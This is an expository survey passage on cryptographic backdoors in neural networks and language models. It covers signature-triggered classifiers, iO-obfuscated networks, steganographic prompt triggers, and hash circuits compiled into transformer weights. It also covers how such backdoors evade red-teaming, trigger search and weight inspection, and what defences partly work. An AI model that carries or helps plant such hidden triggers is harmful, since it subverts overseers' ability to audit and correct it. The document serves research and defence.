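### Why queries and examples do not help

The full proof of black-box undetectability formalizes the earlier argument that a tester who tells h′ from h by queries must have forged a signature. It turns such a tester, T, into a forger. The forger receives the public key vk, trains h, and builds h′, which contains no other key. It then runs T on h′, applies Verify to each query, and outputs the first signature that passes.

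T's advantage is at most the probability that it submits a valid signature, and the forger succeeds with that same probability. A tester with an advantage of 1% could therefore be used to build a forger that succeeds at least 1% of the time.

The forger has every weight of h′, so it could also have given them to T. So even someone who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the two models differ.

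Non-replicability requires a further argument. Suppose the attacker with access to Activate succeeds in returning a new pair of nearby inputs with different labels. If one of these contained a valid signature, the attacker would have made a strong forgery. So, except with negligible probability, both labels come from h, and the attacker has found an ordinary adversarial example of the original classifier. (The ban on returning received inputs has to cover both members of the pair. The paper's formal definition applies it to only one, which would let an attacker pair an old backdoored input with a copy whose signature is damaged.)

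An outsider with no access to Activate can do equally well by generating a new key pair, replacing vk in the model with the new verification key, and running the same attacker on the altered model. The outsider can use the new signing key to answer all of the attacker's requests for backdoored inputs. The pair that the attacker returns depends on h and not on the keys, so it also works against the original model.

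### A 512-bit signature inside a photograph

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) hid Ed25519 signatures in images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ed25519 is a common signature scheme whose signatures are 512 bits long. Each CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255.

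Suppose the attacker uses the last binary digit of 513 colour values, 512 for the signature and one for the desired label, and signs the rest of the image. These values fill 171 of the image's 1,024 pixels. About half already have the right last digit, so on average about 256 values in 150 pixels change, each by one step out of 255. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images is at most √513/255, or about 0.089, and typically about 0.063. These changes are far below the limits researchers commonly use to test robustness on CIFAR-10, which are 8 steps per value or a Euclidean distance of 0.5.

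The signature does not grow with the image, so in a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for the much larger ImageNet collection, the same 513 values are about 0.3% of the total. Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers that Ngo and colleagues also tested, has longer signatures of 2,420 bytes, or 19,360 bits. These fit in the last binary digits of an ImageNet photograph, with a distance of up to 0.55, but in a CIFAR-10 image they would take up more than six of the eight binary digits of every colour value.

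The loan application that Goldwasser and colleagues use as their running example is a poor fit for this construction. If the application contains only a name, an address and a few numbers, its least significant bits cannot hold a 512-bit signature. If the bank also accepted scanned documents, the attacker would have enough space.

Verify also rejects a signature if a single bit is wrong. Resizing or compressing a photograph usually changes the last digits of its pixel values, so Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit raw images. In *Backdoors in ML Models*, their notes on a lecture by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) suggest overwriting the part of the input where the signature would be. But the defender has to guess where that is, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can add an error-correcting code so that the signature survives limited noise.

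### What a reader of the weights can see

Choi and Wu point out that someone with the weights can inspect the verification circuit directly. A customer who specified the architecture can check even more easily, because the delivered network has units and connections that are not in the specification.

The backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that no efficient search can find an input that triggers it, even with access to the weights. An auditor who found the verifier therefore couldn't demonstrate the backdoor in action, but could work out from the circuit what a valid signature would do and disconnect the verifier.

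Goldwasser and colleagues give two ways to make the verifier less conspicuous. One is to make it shallow by having the attacker extend each signature with a full transcript of the steps that Verify would take. The network then only needs to check, for all steps at once, that each step follows from the previous ones, and then confirm that every check succeeded. This takes a fixed number of layers for any signature scheme, but the transcript is much longer than the signature, so the attacker has to alter much more of the input.

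Their other method uses a signature scheme based on lattices, the regular grids of points behind much of post-quantum cryptography. The message m and signature σ are strings of zeros and ones, and the verification key contains matrices A_i and numbers y_i. A signature is valid if m·A_i·σ = y_i modulo q for every i. Without the signing key, it is hard to find a σ that satisfies these equations even approximately. A network can check them in four layers:

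1. The first layer multiplies each bit of m by each bit of σ.
2. The second forms the weighted sums of these products that the equations require, subtracts y_i to get a number z_i, and computes sin(πz_i/q), which is zero exactly when z_i is a multiple of q.
3. The third outputs 1 for each sine that is close enough to zero.
4. The fourth outputs 1 if all of these are 1.

Adding this to a network of depth d gives a network of depth max(d, 4). Goldwasser and colleagues think the result looks more like a trained network than a general-purpose verifier would, but say they cannot prove it is undetectable. Sine units would stand out in most modern networks, and the second layer's weights are numbers copied from a public key.

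van Harskamp tried a disguise in practice, on a small language model called TinyBERT that scores how similar two sentences are. A plain version with 1,024-bit RSA signatures ran as fast as the original model. The disguised version performs both the hashing and the signature check with network-like operations, and took 3.24 seconds where the original took 0.49. About 2.2 seconds of this went on the hash function, an unusual design built for neural networks. van Harskamp found that, as published, it sent some distinct inputs to the same value, and patched it without a security proof. This matters because anyone who can find two messages with the same hash can move a signature from one to the other. The disguise is also thin, since the verifier contains a 65,536-entry multiplication table that a scanner could look for. Text has no low-order bits to hide things in, so even the plain version appends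 256 visible characters to the input.

Press coverage often failed to distinguish between the paper's guarantees. TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* quotes co-author Or Zamir as saying that outsourcing training and using the network as received "can never be secure". Quanta Magazine put "Invisible Doors" in its headline, although its report mentioned the emphasis on relatively simple models. The paper's introduction encourages a broad reading by stating that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions.

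The signature construction works for every classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from someone who can query the model and not inspect it, as TechTalks also explains. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves white-box undetectability only for two kinds of network with one hidden layer, random Fourier feature networks and a similar design with random ReLU units. It gives no backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable for a natural training procedure, which it lists as an open problem. The standard guarantee of obfuscation, the obvious tool to try, is not strong enough for white-box undetectability, according to the paper.

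### Persistence under further training

A customer who never looks at the weights may still change them by training the model further on new data. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss, a measure of the model's errors. The verifier outputs 0 on every input the customer can produce. If its last unit has a threshold or ReLU activation, slightly changing a weight inside the verifier normally leaves the output at 0. The gradient for those weights is then zero, so they do not change while the rest of the model adapts.

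Goldwasser and colleagues prove a more general theorem. They call a network persistent for a loss ℓ if the gradient ∇ℓ(w) is zero at its current weights w. For every network N, they construct a network N′ that computes the same function, is one layer deeper and about three times as large, and is persistent for every loss.

N′ consists of three copies of N and a final unit that takes a majority vote. The copies output 0 or 1, and the final unit outputs 1 if

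1·v₁ + 1·v₂ + 1·v₃ ≥ 3/2.

Changing one weight inside a copy alters at most one vote, and the other two still agree, so the majority stays the same. In the final unit, the threshold can take any value between 0 and 3, or any one coefficient can take any value above −1/2, without changing the result. Small changes to any single weight therefore don't affect the output, so all the partial derivatives are zero and gradient descent never changes the network.

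This protection is much weaker than it sounds. The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, and a network made entirely of such units has a zero gradient almost everywhere, even without the extra copies. That is why nobody trains such networks by ordinary gradient descent. A customer who tried to fine-tune N′ would also see that no weights had changed and would have good reason to be suspicious.

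"Every loss" here means every loss that depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. Many training runs add weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights regardless of the outputs. If it shrinks the final unit's three coefficients but not its threshold, the unit stops firing once the coefficients fall below 1/2.

A customer can also change the model in ways that do not follow the gradient:

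- Noise on all the weights at once can alter two votes together, and the proof covers changes to only one weight. The AND gate in the paper outputs 1 if x + y ≥ 2, so it fails as soon as noise makes either coefficient slightly smaller. A careful attacker would set the threshold at 3/2.
- Pruning removes units that are inactive on clean data. The last unit of the verifier is inactive on all clean data, so this procedure would tend to select it, and removing it disables the backdoor.
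- Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one's outputs. If the customer has no validly signed inputs, those outputs contain no trace of the backdoor, and the new network will not learn it.

The theorem shows that a few rounds of ordinary fine-tuning do not necessarily remove every backdoor. It does not guarantee that a backdoor will survive if the attacker's customer routinely prunes or distils models.

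### A working version for image classifiers

Ngo and colleagues built the attack for ResNet-18, a common image classifier. They ran the signature check as a separate program next to the network instead of building it out of network units. The program extracts a message and signature from fixed positions in the image. If the signature is valid, it makes the model output the class just before the correct one. They measured the following accuracies:

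| Images | Signature scheme | Clean model | Signature in the wrong place | Valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ed25519 | 92.26% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | Ed25519 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet | Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

Moving the signature by even one pixel stopped it from working. The accuracies confirm that the attack works, but only the proof supports the claim that it is undetectable.

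The running time is more informative. Extracting and checking a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 needed to classify an ImageNet photograph. The ratio was smaller for the larger networks ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and Ngo and colleagues expect parallel extraction to reduce it. The program has to look for a signature in every image, so a customer who timed the model could notice that it is slow. The definition of black-box undetectability does not cover this, because under it the tester sees outputs but not response times.

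Unlike the original construction, the implementation signs only a text chosen by the attacker and the image's correct label, not the image itself. Someone who obtained one backdoored image could therefore copy all its last digits into another image of the same size, and the signature would still be valid. Ngo and colleagues repeat the 2022 paper's proof of non-replicability, but that proof relies on a signature that covers the rest of the input. The attack as they describe it therefore lacks non-replicability, though signing a hash of the image's other digits would restore it.

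### Signatures as protection

A model's owner can use the same mechanism as a watermark to prove that the model is theirs. Ngo and colleagues took 100 images of handwritten digits, used a secret key to assign each an arbitrary label, and signed them. With the signatures, an auditor got the assigned label every time from both the CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet model. Without valid signatures, the output matched the assigned label 14% of the time on the CIFAR-10 model and 0% on the ImageNet model.

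In another experiment, 100 simulated users each received a separate copy of a model with its own labels for the same images, so that an owner could trace a leaked copy. Every copy matched its own labels perfectly and matched another user's labels at most 23% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

The proof that the watermark survives any change to the classifier assumes that the verifier stays in place. But in the paper's scenario, a thief obtains the model's files through malware or an insider and can then delete the verifier. The paper acknowledges that the watermark does not protect against distillation.

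User authentication reverses the roles, so that a valid signature unlocks the correct outputs. With the right key, the model was as accurate as the clean one. With a wrong key, accuracy fell to 9.91% on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on ImageNet, about what random guessing achieves. In this protocol, users submit their signing key with each query, and the system signs on their behalf. Signing on the user's own machine would be safer, because the operator would never see the key.

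*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) had earlier used signatures to defend against adversarial examples. Each genuine input comes with a signature, which the classifier checks to detect tampering. With a suitable error-correcting code, the classifier withstands efficient attackers who change a constant fraction of the input. An attacker with unlimited computing power could forge a short signature and succeed with far fewer changes, so adversarial examples exist but nobody can find them efficiently.

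This defence depends on a trusted source signing each input before an attacker can alter it. A camera could sign its photographs as it takes them. Loan applications are harder to protect, because the person who supplies the input may also be the attacker.

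## Obfuscated neural networks

Program obfuscation is an obvious way to hide a signature backdoor's verifier from someone who reads the weights. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues proved in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) that this works for networks of any depth, but only if honest trainers obfuscate their models too.

### What indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees

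Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing except its outputs, so having the code would be no more useful than being able to query it. Boaz Barak and colleagues called this ideal a "virtual black box" in 2001 and proved that no general method can achieve it. They proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm that turns one Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, into another. It must meet two conditions:

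- The new circuit gives the same output as the old one on every input.
- If two circuits C₀ and C₁ have the same size and agree on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell iO(C₀) from iO(C₁) with more than a negligible advantage.

For example, one circuit might compute (a + b)² and another a² + 2ab + b². After obfuscation, nobody can tell which formula the programmer used. The circuits must have equal size because the length of the obfuscated circuit could otherwise reveal the formula, but a programmer can always pad the smaller one with gates that do nothing.

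This guarantee does not cover two circuits that differ on even one input. The honest and backdoored models compute different functions because validly signed inputs trigger the signature backdoor, even though outsiders cannot find those inputs. This is probably why Goldwasser and colleagues thought iO too weak for white-box undetectability, though they did not state their reason. They had also asked for a backdoor in a natural training procedure, and natural training does not produce obfuscated circuits.

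Kalavasis and colleagues use a pseudorandom generator to solve the problem of the differing functions. They make obfuscation part of the honest algorithm instead of solving the problem of natural training.

### From a network to a circuit and back

The honest trainer in their set-up trains a network by any method, converts it to a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back to a network. The dishonest trainer does the same with one extra step, the third below:

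1. Train a network f that takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1.
2. Convert f to a circuit C that reads the first k binary digits of each input. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the circuit's output is within L/2^k of the network's. With L = 100 and k = 20, the error is at most 0.0001.
3. Insert a hidden check into C.
4. Obfuscate the circuit.
5. Convert the obfuscated circuit to a network with ReLU units.

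The hidden check uses the last few digits of each input number, which hardly affect the honest output. Write m for the leading digits of all the inputs, and let the trailing digits contain a λ-bit string u and a signature σ. The trainer picks a random λ-bit seed s\* and a signature key pair, and uses a pseudorandom generator PRG that stretches λ bits to 2λ. The backdoored circuit returns a value c of the trainer's choice if

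PRG(u) = PRG(s\*) and Verify(vk, m, σ) accepts,

and otherwise returns what C would. To activate the backdoor, the key holder signs m and writes s\* and the signature into the trailing digits. If the first k′ digits of each number are left alone, no number changes by more than 2^−k′, which is about 0.004 for k′ = 8.

As in the original signature construction, the signature is meant to make the backdoor non-replicable. The security of the signature scheme is enough for this, because the circuit contains only the public verification key. Kalavasis and colleagues write that non-replicability also depends on obfuscation, since an inspector could otherwise read the signing key, but that key isn't in the circuit. A more important qualification is that the final network accepts real numbers, so anyone can change a backdoored input by less than the circuit's precision and obtain a technically new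 one. The backdoor is therefore non-replicable only if inputs that share the same k digits count as the same input.

Converting the circuit back to a network is awkward because a ReLU network is continuous, while a binary digit jumps from 0 to 1. The network has to approximate the jump with a very steep slope, and it gets digits wrong when an input is too close to a jump. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore adapt a method by Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani, which runs the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of the input and takes the median result. Each of the n numbers in the input can be too close to a jump in at most one copy, so at least n + 1 copies are read correctly and the median lies within the range of their results.

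The published accuracy proof has a gap here. It assumes that the circuit's output barely changes between neighbouring inputs, but the backdoored circuit's output can jump to c when the last digit matches the required value. The backdoor still works because a backdoored input has exactly k digits and the shifts are small and upward, so all the shifted copies have the same first k digits as the original. The network can misread only the unshifted copy, so the median is still c.

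### From the honest model to the backdoored one

The proof of undetectability cannot compare C directly with the backdoored circuit, because they compute different functions. It goes through an intermediate circuit C_r, which is the backdoored circuit with a 2λ-bit string r in place of PRG(s\*). (The paper's appendix prints PRG(r) where the argument needs r itself.)

1. **Start with the honest model**, the obfuscation of C.
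2. **Replace C with C_r for a truly random r.** The generator can produce at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible strings, so the chance that r is one of them is at most 2^−λ, or less than 10^−38 for λ = 128. Otherwise no u can pass the check, so C_r and C agree on every input. By the assumption that the obfuscator is secure, no efficient tester notices the replacement.
3. **Replace r with PRG(s\*).** This gives the backdoored circuit. Suppose a tester could notice the change. Someone with a string z of unknown origin could then build C_z, obfuscate it, run the tester and learn whether z came from the generator. This would contradict the assumption that the generator is secure, which follows from the existence of one-way functions.
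4. **Convert the circuits to networks.** This step needs no assumption. The conversion is a public, efficient procedure, so a tester who could tell the networks apart could also tell the circuits apart by converting them first.

The tester's total advantage is at most the sum of the negligible amounts from the second and third steps. This argument does not use signatures.

Kalavasis and colleagues also explain why the trainer needs random puzzles that are hard on average, which the pseudorandom generator provides. Hiding a logical formula that has a solution in the backdoored model and none in the honest one would not be enough. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is considered hard, but the usual assumption is only that no efficient algorithm decides this for every formula. For any particular formula with a solution, there is a trivial tester that has the solution written into it.

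The proof also omits a step in which the honest trainer pads C before obfuscating it. This step is needed because the iO guarantee applies only to circuits of the same size, and C is smaller than C_r. The padding must be as large as a pseudorandom generator and a signature verifier combined. It is easy to add, but it means that every honest supplier must make C large enough to contain a backdoor.

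### Language models

A language model takes a prompt, a sequence of words or word fragments called tokens, and returns probabilities for the next token. Kalavasis and colleagues put an honest language model and a malicious one inside the delivered model. The malicious one takes over when the prompt contains the secret seed. They suggest a student could use such a backdoor to alter academic records through an automated assistant.

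Text has no trailing digits, so the seed has to go somewhere else. Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function that hides a binary code in a prompt, and a second function that recovers the code from the altered prompt. The delivered model applies the second function to every prompt and compares PRG of the result with the stored value. The proof is the same as before, but for the honest model to have the same size, its padding must now be large enough for an entire second language model.

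For classifiers, the theorem limits how much any number in the input can change. The language model version has no such limit. Its definition requires only that the code can be recovered from the altered prompt, so a function that replaced the user's entire prompt with the code would satisfy it.

Kalavasis and colleagues use typos to illustrate a steganographic function, but they do not build one. A word with its normal spelling stands for 0, and the same word with a common typo stands for 1. A 128-bit seed would then need 128 suitable words, about 64 of them misspelled, which most readers would notice. A code that used the positions of the typos could need fewer of them. A prompt with 1,000 suitable words has more than 2^128 ways to place 19 typos, so 19 would be enough.

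This version has no signature, so anyone who can decode one backdoored prompt can reuse its seed. Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicability for language models as an open problem, because it is unclear which part of a text should be signed and which should hold the signature.

They also concede that a defender could disrupt these particular attacks by adding noise to a classifier's inputs or by having another language model correct typos in the prompts. They expect attackers to find ways around such fixes, as has often happened in cryptography, but do not work out an example.

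### The honest model is obfuscated too

Because honest networks also have to go through the obfuscator, Bogdanov and colleagues call them "more contrived and less natural" than those in their own construction. This is a strong objection. A customer who expected a ResNet-18 would instead find layers that extract binary digits, a huge circuit of logic gates and a sorting procedure for the median, and could see that this was the wrong network without breaking any cryptography.

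Goldwasser and colleagues had already raised this objection in 2022 against an earlier use of obfuscation, in *Spoofing Generalization* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2021). That paper considers a customer who has a model and its training data but cannot get fresh data. It uses iO and a special kind of signature scheme to construct a model that is right on every training example. On new examples, the model is either always right or right only half the time, with equal probability, and no efficient tester can determine which with accuracy above 2/3. Later papers, including those of Goldwasser and Kalavasis, describe the model that is right half the time as wrong on everything outside the training data. With two labels, however, a model that was always wrong on new examples would be useful, because one could reverse its answers.

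A spoofed model of this kind fails on half of all new inputs, whereas a backdoored model fails only on inputs that almost never occur by chance. Fresh data would expose the spoofed model quickly, as it has only about one chance in a million of being right on all 20 of 20 new examples. The result matters where new data is very expensive, as in Moitra and colleagues' example of a drug company that publishes a model based on a large clinical study. They also prove a version without cryptographic assumptions, but it holds only against testers with less computing time than the trainer.

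Kalavasis and colleagues defend their set-up by arguing that companies have good reasons to obfuscate their models. Published weights can reveal how a model works and some of its training data, and competitors can reuse parts of the network for other tasks. Many companies therefore keep their best language models on their own servers and pay to answer every query. With obfuscation, they could hand over the weights and let customers run the models themselves. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source code.

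This makes it plausible that companies would want obfuscation, but part of the argument relies on virtual black-box obfuscation, which Barak and colleagues proved impossible in general. iO guarantees only that an obfuscated model reveals no more than the obfuscation of any other circuit of the same size that computes the same function. The model may still reveal more than its outputs do, and it is not clear how well iO would protect training data. Machine code is not a close comparison either, because reverse engineers regularly work out what it does. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, its customers can only submit queries, so the much simpler signature backdoor is already undetectable to them.

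The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about accepting obfuscated models. It gives little reason to distrust a network delivered in the architecture the customer ordered. But if suppliers began delivering models obfuscated in this way, customers could not count on finding every backdoor by inspecting the weights, and would have to check how suppliers produced the models.

### Assumptions and cost

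For years iO had only candidate constructions, and cryptographers broke several of them. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a construction that is secure under four assumptions. Two concern the difficulty of solving linear equations with random errors, a third concerns pseudorandom generators whose output bits each depend on only a few input bits, and the fourth concerns pairings, a tool from elliptic curve cryptography. The three researchers later removed one of the assumptions about linear equations. Most cryptographers now think iO exists. However, a large quantum computer would break the assumption about pairings, so a backdoor hidden with this construction would not be safe from a tester who had one.

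The computation required is a much bigger obstacle for an attacker. In 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues described the iO-based backdoors as "concretely inefficient" and far from practical, and Choudhary and colleagues also called iO impractical. A rough calculation gives the size of the circuit before obfuscation. ResNet-18 performs about 1.8 billion multiplications to classify one ImageNet photograph. At 8-bit precision each multiplication takes several hundred gates, so the circuit has several hundred billion. Converting it back to a network then takes 2n + 1 copies of the circuit, where n is the number of values in the input. A 224 × 224 colour photograph contains 150,528 values, which means 301,057 copies and around 10^17 gates in total. An engineer could avoid the copies because pixel values are whole numbers, but the obfuscated circuit would still be far larger than the original.

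Part of the reason is that the security proofs for constructions like that of Jain, Lin and Sahai go through every possible input in turn, losing some security at each step. The keys inside the obfuscated circuit have to grow with the length of the input to compensate, and the photograph above is 1.2 million bits long.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They leave open whether a weaker tool than iO would be enough, and whether practical obfuscation methods without a security proof could produce a working version. One approach that needs less computation is to build cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. However, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that this approach does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

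## Language models with cryptographic circuits in their weights

An attacker who needs to hide what a backdoor does, but not that it exists, can avoid most of the overhead of obfuscation. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues took this approach in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), writing a cryptographic circuit directly into a transformer's weights. An auditor who reads the weights may notice the circuit but still be unable to trigger the backdoor.

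### Unelicitable but not undetectable

The LessWrong post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* retells an example by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano of an unelicitable backdoor, meaning one whose trigger no efficient search can find. In the example, a model behaves badly only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Its developers use adversarial training, in which a second model looks for inputs that cause bad behaviour and the developers penalise the first model for each one. The second model cannot factor RSA-2048, so it never finds the bad behaviour and training never removes it. The first model can recognise the factors without being able to compute them, because checking a proposed answer takes only one multiplication.

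Designing a backdoor is easier than factoring RSA-2048, because the designer can choose the answer first, compute a puzzle from it, and put only the puzzle in the model.

Unelicitability and undetectability do not imply each other in general. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is unelicitable but visible in the weights, while their random Fourier feature backdoor is white-box undetectable but gives the key holder no advantage over outsiders. If honest models never show the hidden behaviour, however, white-box undetectability implies unelicitability, because a search that found the behaviour would distinguish backdoored models from honest ones.

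Draguns and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully white-box undetectable but argue that these backdoors can be harder to detect than some earlier designs.

### A hash function made of transformer layers

The backdoor relies mainly on a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input into a short string of bits. The function is easy to compute, but no one knows an efficient way to find an input that gives a chosen output. In outline, the backdoored model hashes part of every prompt and compares the result with a stored value. If they match, the hidden behaviour starts.

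In each transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The feed-forward units compute weighted sums, so they can imitate threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a set value and 0 otherwise. For example, a gate with weight −1 on input a, weight +1 on input b, and a threshold of 1 computes "b and not a". Threshold gates can be combined to build any Boolean circuit, including one that computes a hash function.

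*Tracr* (2023) had already compiled short, readable programs into transformer weights, though its purpose was to let people test interpretability tools on models they fully understand. It describes it as very unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way. A backdoor requires much less compiling, because the attacker can put a compiled circuit next to a normally trained language model.

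The size of the circuit still matters. In *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026) compiled small versions of several hash functions and measured how the circuits grow. For Keccak, the function behind the SHA-3 standard, hashing a single block of input takes about 6 layers per round plus 2 more, and the widest layer has 275 gates for each bit of the function's word length. Full-size SHA-3 has 24 rounds and 64-bit words, so the full circuit would have about 146 layers, the widest with 17,600 gates. Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers.

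Domunco and colleagues also describe a version that gives every gate its own token and uses attention to carry values between gates. Its feed-forward layers are narrow, but full-size SHA-3 would need more than 400,000 tokens. The design also assumes an idealised form of attention that standard transformers cannot reproduce exactly.

These figures suggest that full SHA-3 would be conspicuous in a small model. However, they depend partly on the compiler, and nobody has confirmed the formulas at full size. An attacker could also choose a simpler function, such as a candidate one-way function in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Such functions need far fewer layers.

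### Hiding what the backdoor does

The simplest design stores the trigger itself in the weights, where an auditor who finds the check can read it. Storing only the trigger's hash prevents this, but anyone with the weights can still activate the backdoor without knowing the trigger. The hash comparison has to produce a signal that indicates a match, and they can turn that signal on manually and watch what the model does.

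To close this gap, the attacker can also encrypt the instructions for the hidden behaviour with a key that the model can compute only from the trigger. An auditor who forces the "match" signal then gets gibberish, because the model decrypts the instructions with the wrong key.

*Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) described this kind of lock for ordinary software. In one example, Alice wants to search a patent database for a "smoke detector with snooze alarm" without revealing her idea to the database's owner. Her program hashes every five-word sequence in the database and compares the result with a stored value. When it finds a match, it uses those five words to derive a key and decrypt an instruction to report back to her. An owner who inspects the program learns her idea only if the database already contains it.

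Riordan and Schneier point out that such a lock fails if someone can guess the secret from a list of likely candidates. The same applies to a language model. An auditor can copy the hash function out of the model and run it as ordinary software, at perhaps a billion guesses per second. At that rate, trying a million company names would take a thousandth of a second. Trying every combination of four words drawn at random from a list of 7,776, a common way to make passphrases, would take at most 42 days. Ten such words have about 2^129 combinations, which is too many to try. So a backdoor that responds to a date or a customer's name may be easy to trigger even though its hash function is secure.

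The protection also ends when the attacker uses the trigger where the defender can see it. Riordan and Schneier concede that anyone with both the program and the information that activates it can learn everything. A customer who keeps a log of prompts could replay them after an incident, find the one that set off the backdoor and decrypt the hidden instructions. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, anyone who sees it can reuse it, so this simple design lacks non-replicability.

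### Searching for triggers by optimisation

Many methods for finding backdoors in language models try to reconstruct the trigger. A typical one appends a string of tokens to ordinary prompts and changes the string step by step to make a suspicious response more likely. This works only if a partly correct trigger has some effect.

A hash function removes that clue because changing one bit of the input changes about half the output bits unpredictably. The hash of a nearly correct guess is therefore no closer to the stored value than the hash of a random guess. The search also needs a target response, which the auditor doesn't know if the attacker has encrypted the hidden behaviour.

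Trigger search has a mixed record even without cryptography. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) criticises several earlier methods because none was shown to recover the true trigger and most need models already known to be clean. Kaneko tested an existing method, Piccolo, on backdoors that fire only when a prompt contains all of k secret strings. Piccolo proposed likely triggers, the backdoored model's responses served as labels, and a second model learned the rule from these examples. For k up to 2, this worked as well as training on correct labels. For k between 3 and 8, it took about three times as many examples. At k = 10, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

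When red-teamers try to provoke bad behaviour in a model and find none, the result is therefore almost no evidence that the model lacks a cryptographic backdoor. It is still useful evidence against accidental faults, because nothing in ordinary training rewards making a bad behaviour depend on the hash of a secret phrase. Red-teaming is therefore more useful to an auditor who distrusts the training process than to one who distrusts the supplier.

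One alternative is to estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that causes it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares two approaches. Importance sampling needs to find such inputs, so a cryptographic trigger would defeat it as it defeats red-teaming. The other methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations and do not need a triggering input. But a perfect estimate would still be of limited help here, because the attacker can use the trigger at any time even if a random prompt would set off the backdoor with a probability of only 2^−128.

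An auditor may not even be able to determine that a trigger exists. If the circuit uses a secure pseudorandom generator instead of a hash function, as in the obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues, no efficient test can distinguish a stored value that has a trigger from a random value that almost certainly has none.

### Training instead of compiling

Draguns and colleagues set the weights directly, which requires access to the model file. An attacker who can only poison the training data faces an obstacle, because Kaneko proved that if training can learn a secret rule from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can learn it too.

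Kaneko's experiments tested this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. A secret rule multiplied each number by a weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. A sequence was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. In the easy version, the rule depended only on the number at one secret position. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random, which makes the rule a small case of learning with rounding, a problem that cryptographers use as a basis for encryption.

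The attacker trained a model to give a fixed reply to triggers. The defender trained another copy of the same original model to classify whether a sequence was a trigger. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Guessing would give 50%.

| Rule | Attacker, new sequences | Defender, new sequences | Attacker, training sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
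| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Sixteen random weights | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples for the hard rule but learned nothing that applied to new ones. With only 16 numbers, the rule is too small to be cryptographically hard, so Kaneko relies instead on its known difficulty for gradient-based training. The result is therefore evidence about what gradient descent can learn, and a specialised algorithm might do better.

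A rule can be learnable even if its output looks random. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) showed that transformers can learn to predict the output of permuted congruential generators, a widely used family that passes demanding statistical tests but was not designed for cryptography. The models could also predict the output of generators with parameters they had not seen in training.

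Domunco and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can learn the hash functions they compiled, and the question remains unresolved. Kaneko's theorem does not settle it for a fixed secret phrase, because an auditor checking a new model has no examples of the trigger. The attacker, however, would have to ensure that training on the phrase left no trace of it in the weights that a search could find.

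### Spotting and removing the circuit

The strongest reply to Draguns and colleagues is that an auditor may not need to know the trigger. An ordinary language model has no obvious use for a hash function whose output it compares with a fixed value, so finding one is reason enough to reject the model.

Compiled weights can be easy to recognise. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, note that the weights Tracr produces are mostly zeros, while trained weights are dense and irregular. They generated about 533,000 small programs, compiled them, and trained another transformer to recover each program from its weights. On 1,000 new examples, it reproduced 26% of the programs exactly, and 73% of the programs it produced behaved the same way as the originals.

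That is encouraging for defenders, but the programs had only 5 to 12 lines, and the decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiled. It also worked on whole models that Tracr had compiled, whereas an auditor would have to find one circuit among billions of trained weights. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest training a decompiler to look only for particular features, such as backdoors. They also mention compressing compiled models, which may make their weights look more natural. An attacker might use such compression to disguise a circuit. Even a perfect decompiler would not reveal the trigger, because it would return only the hash function and the stored value.

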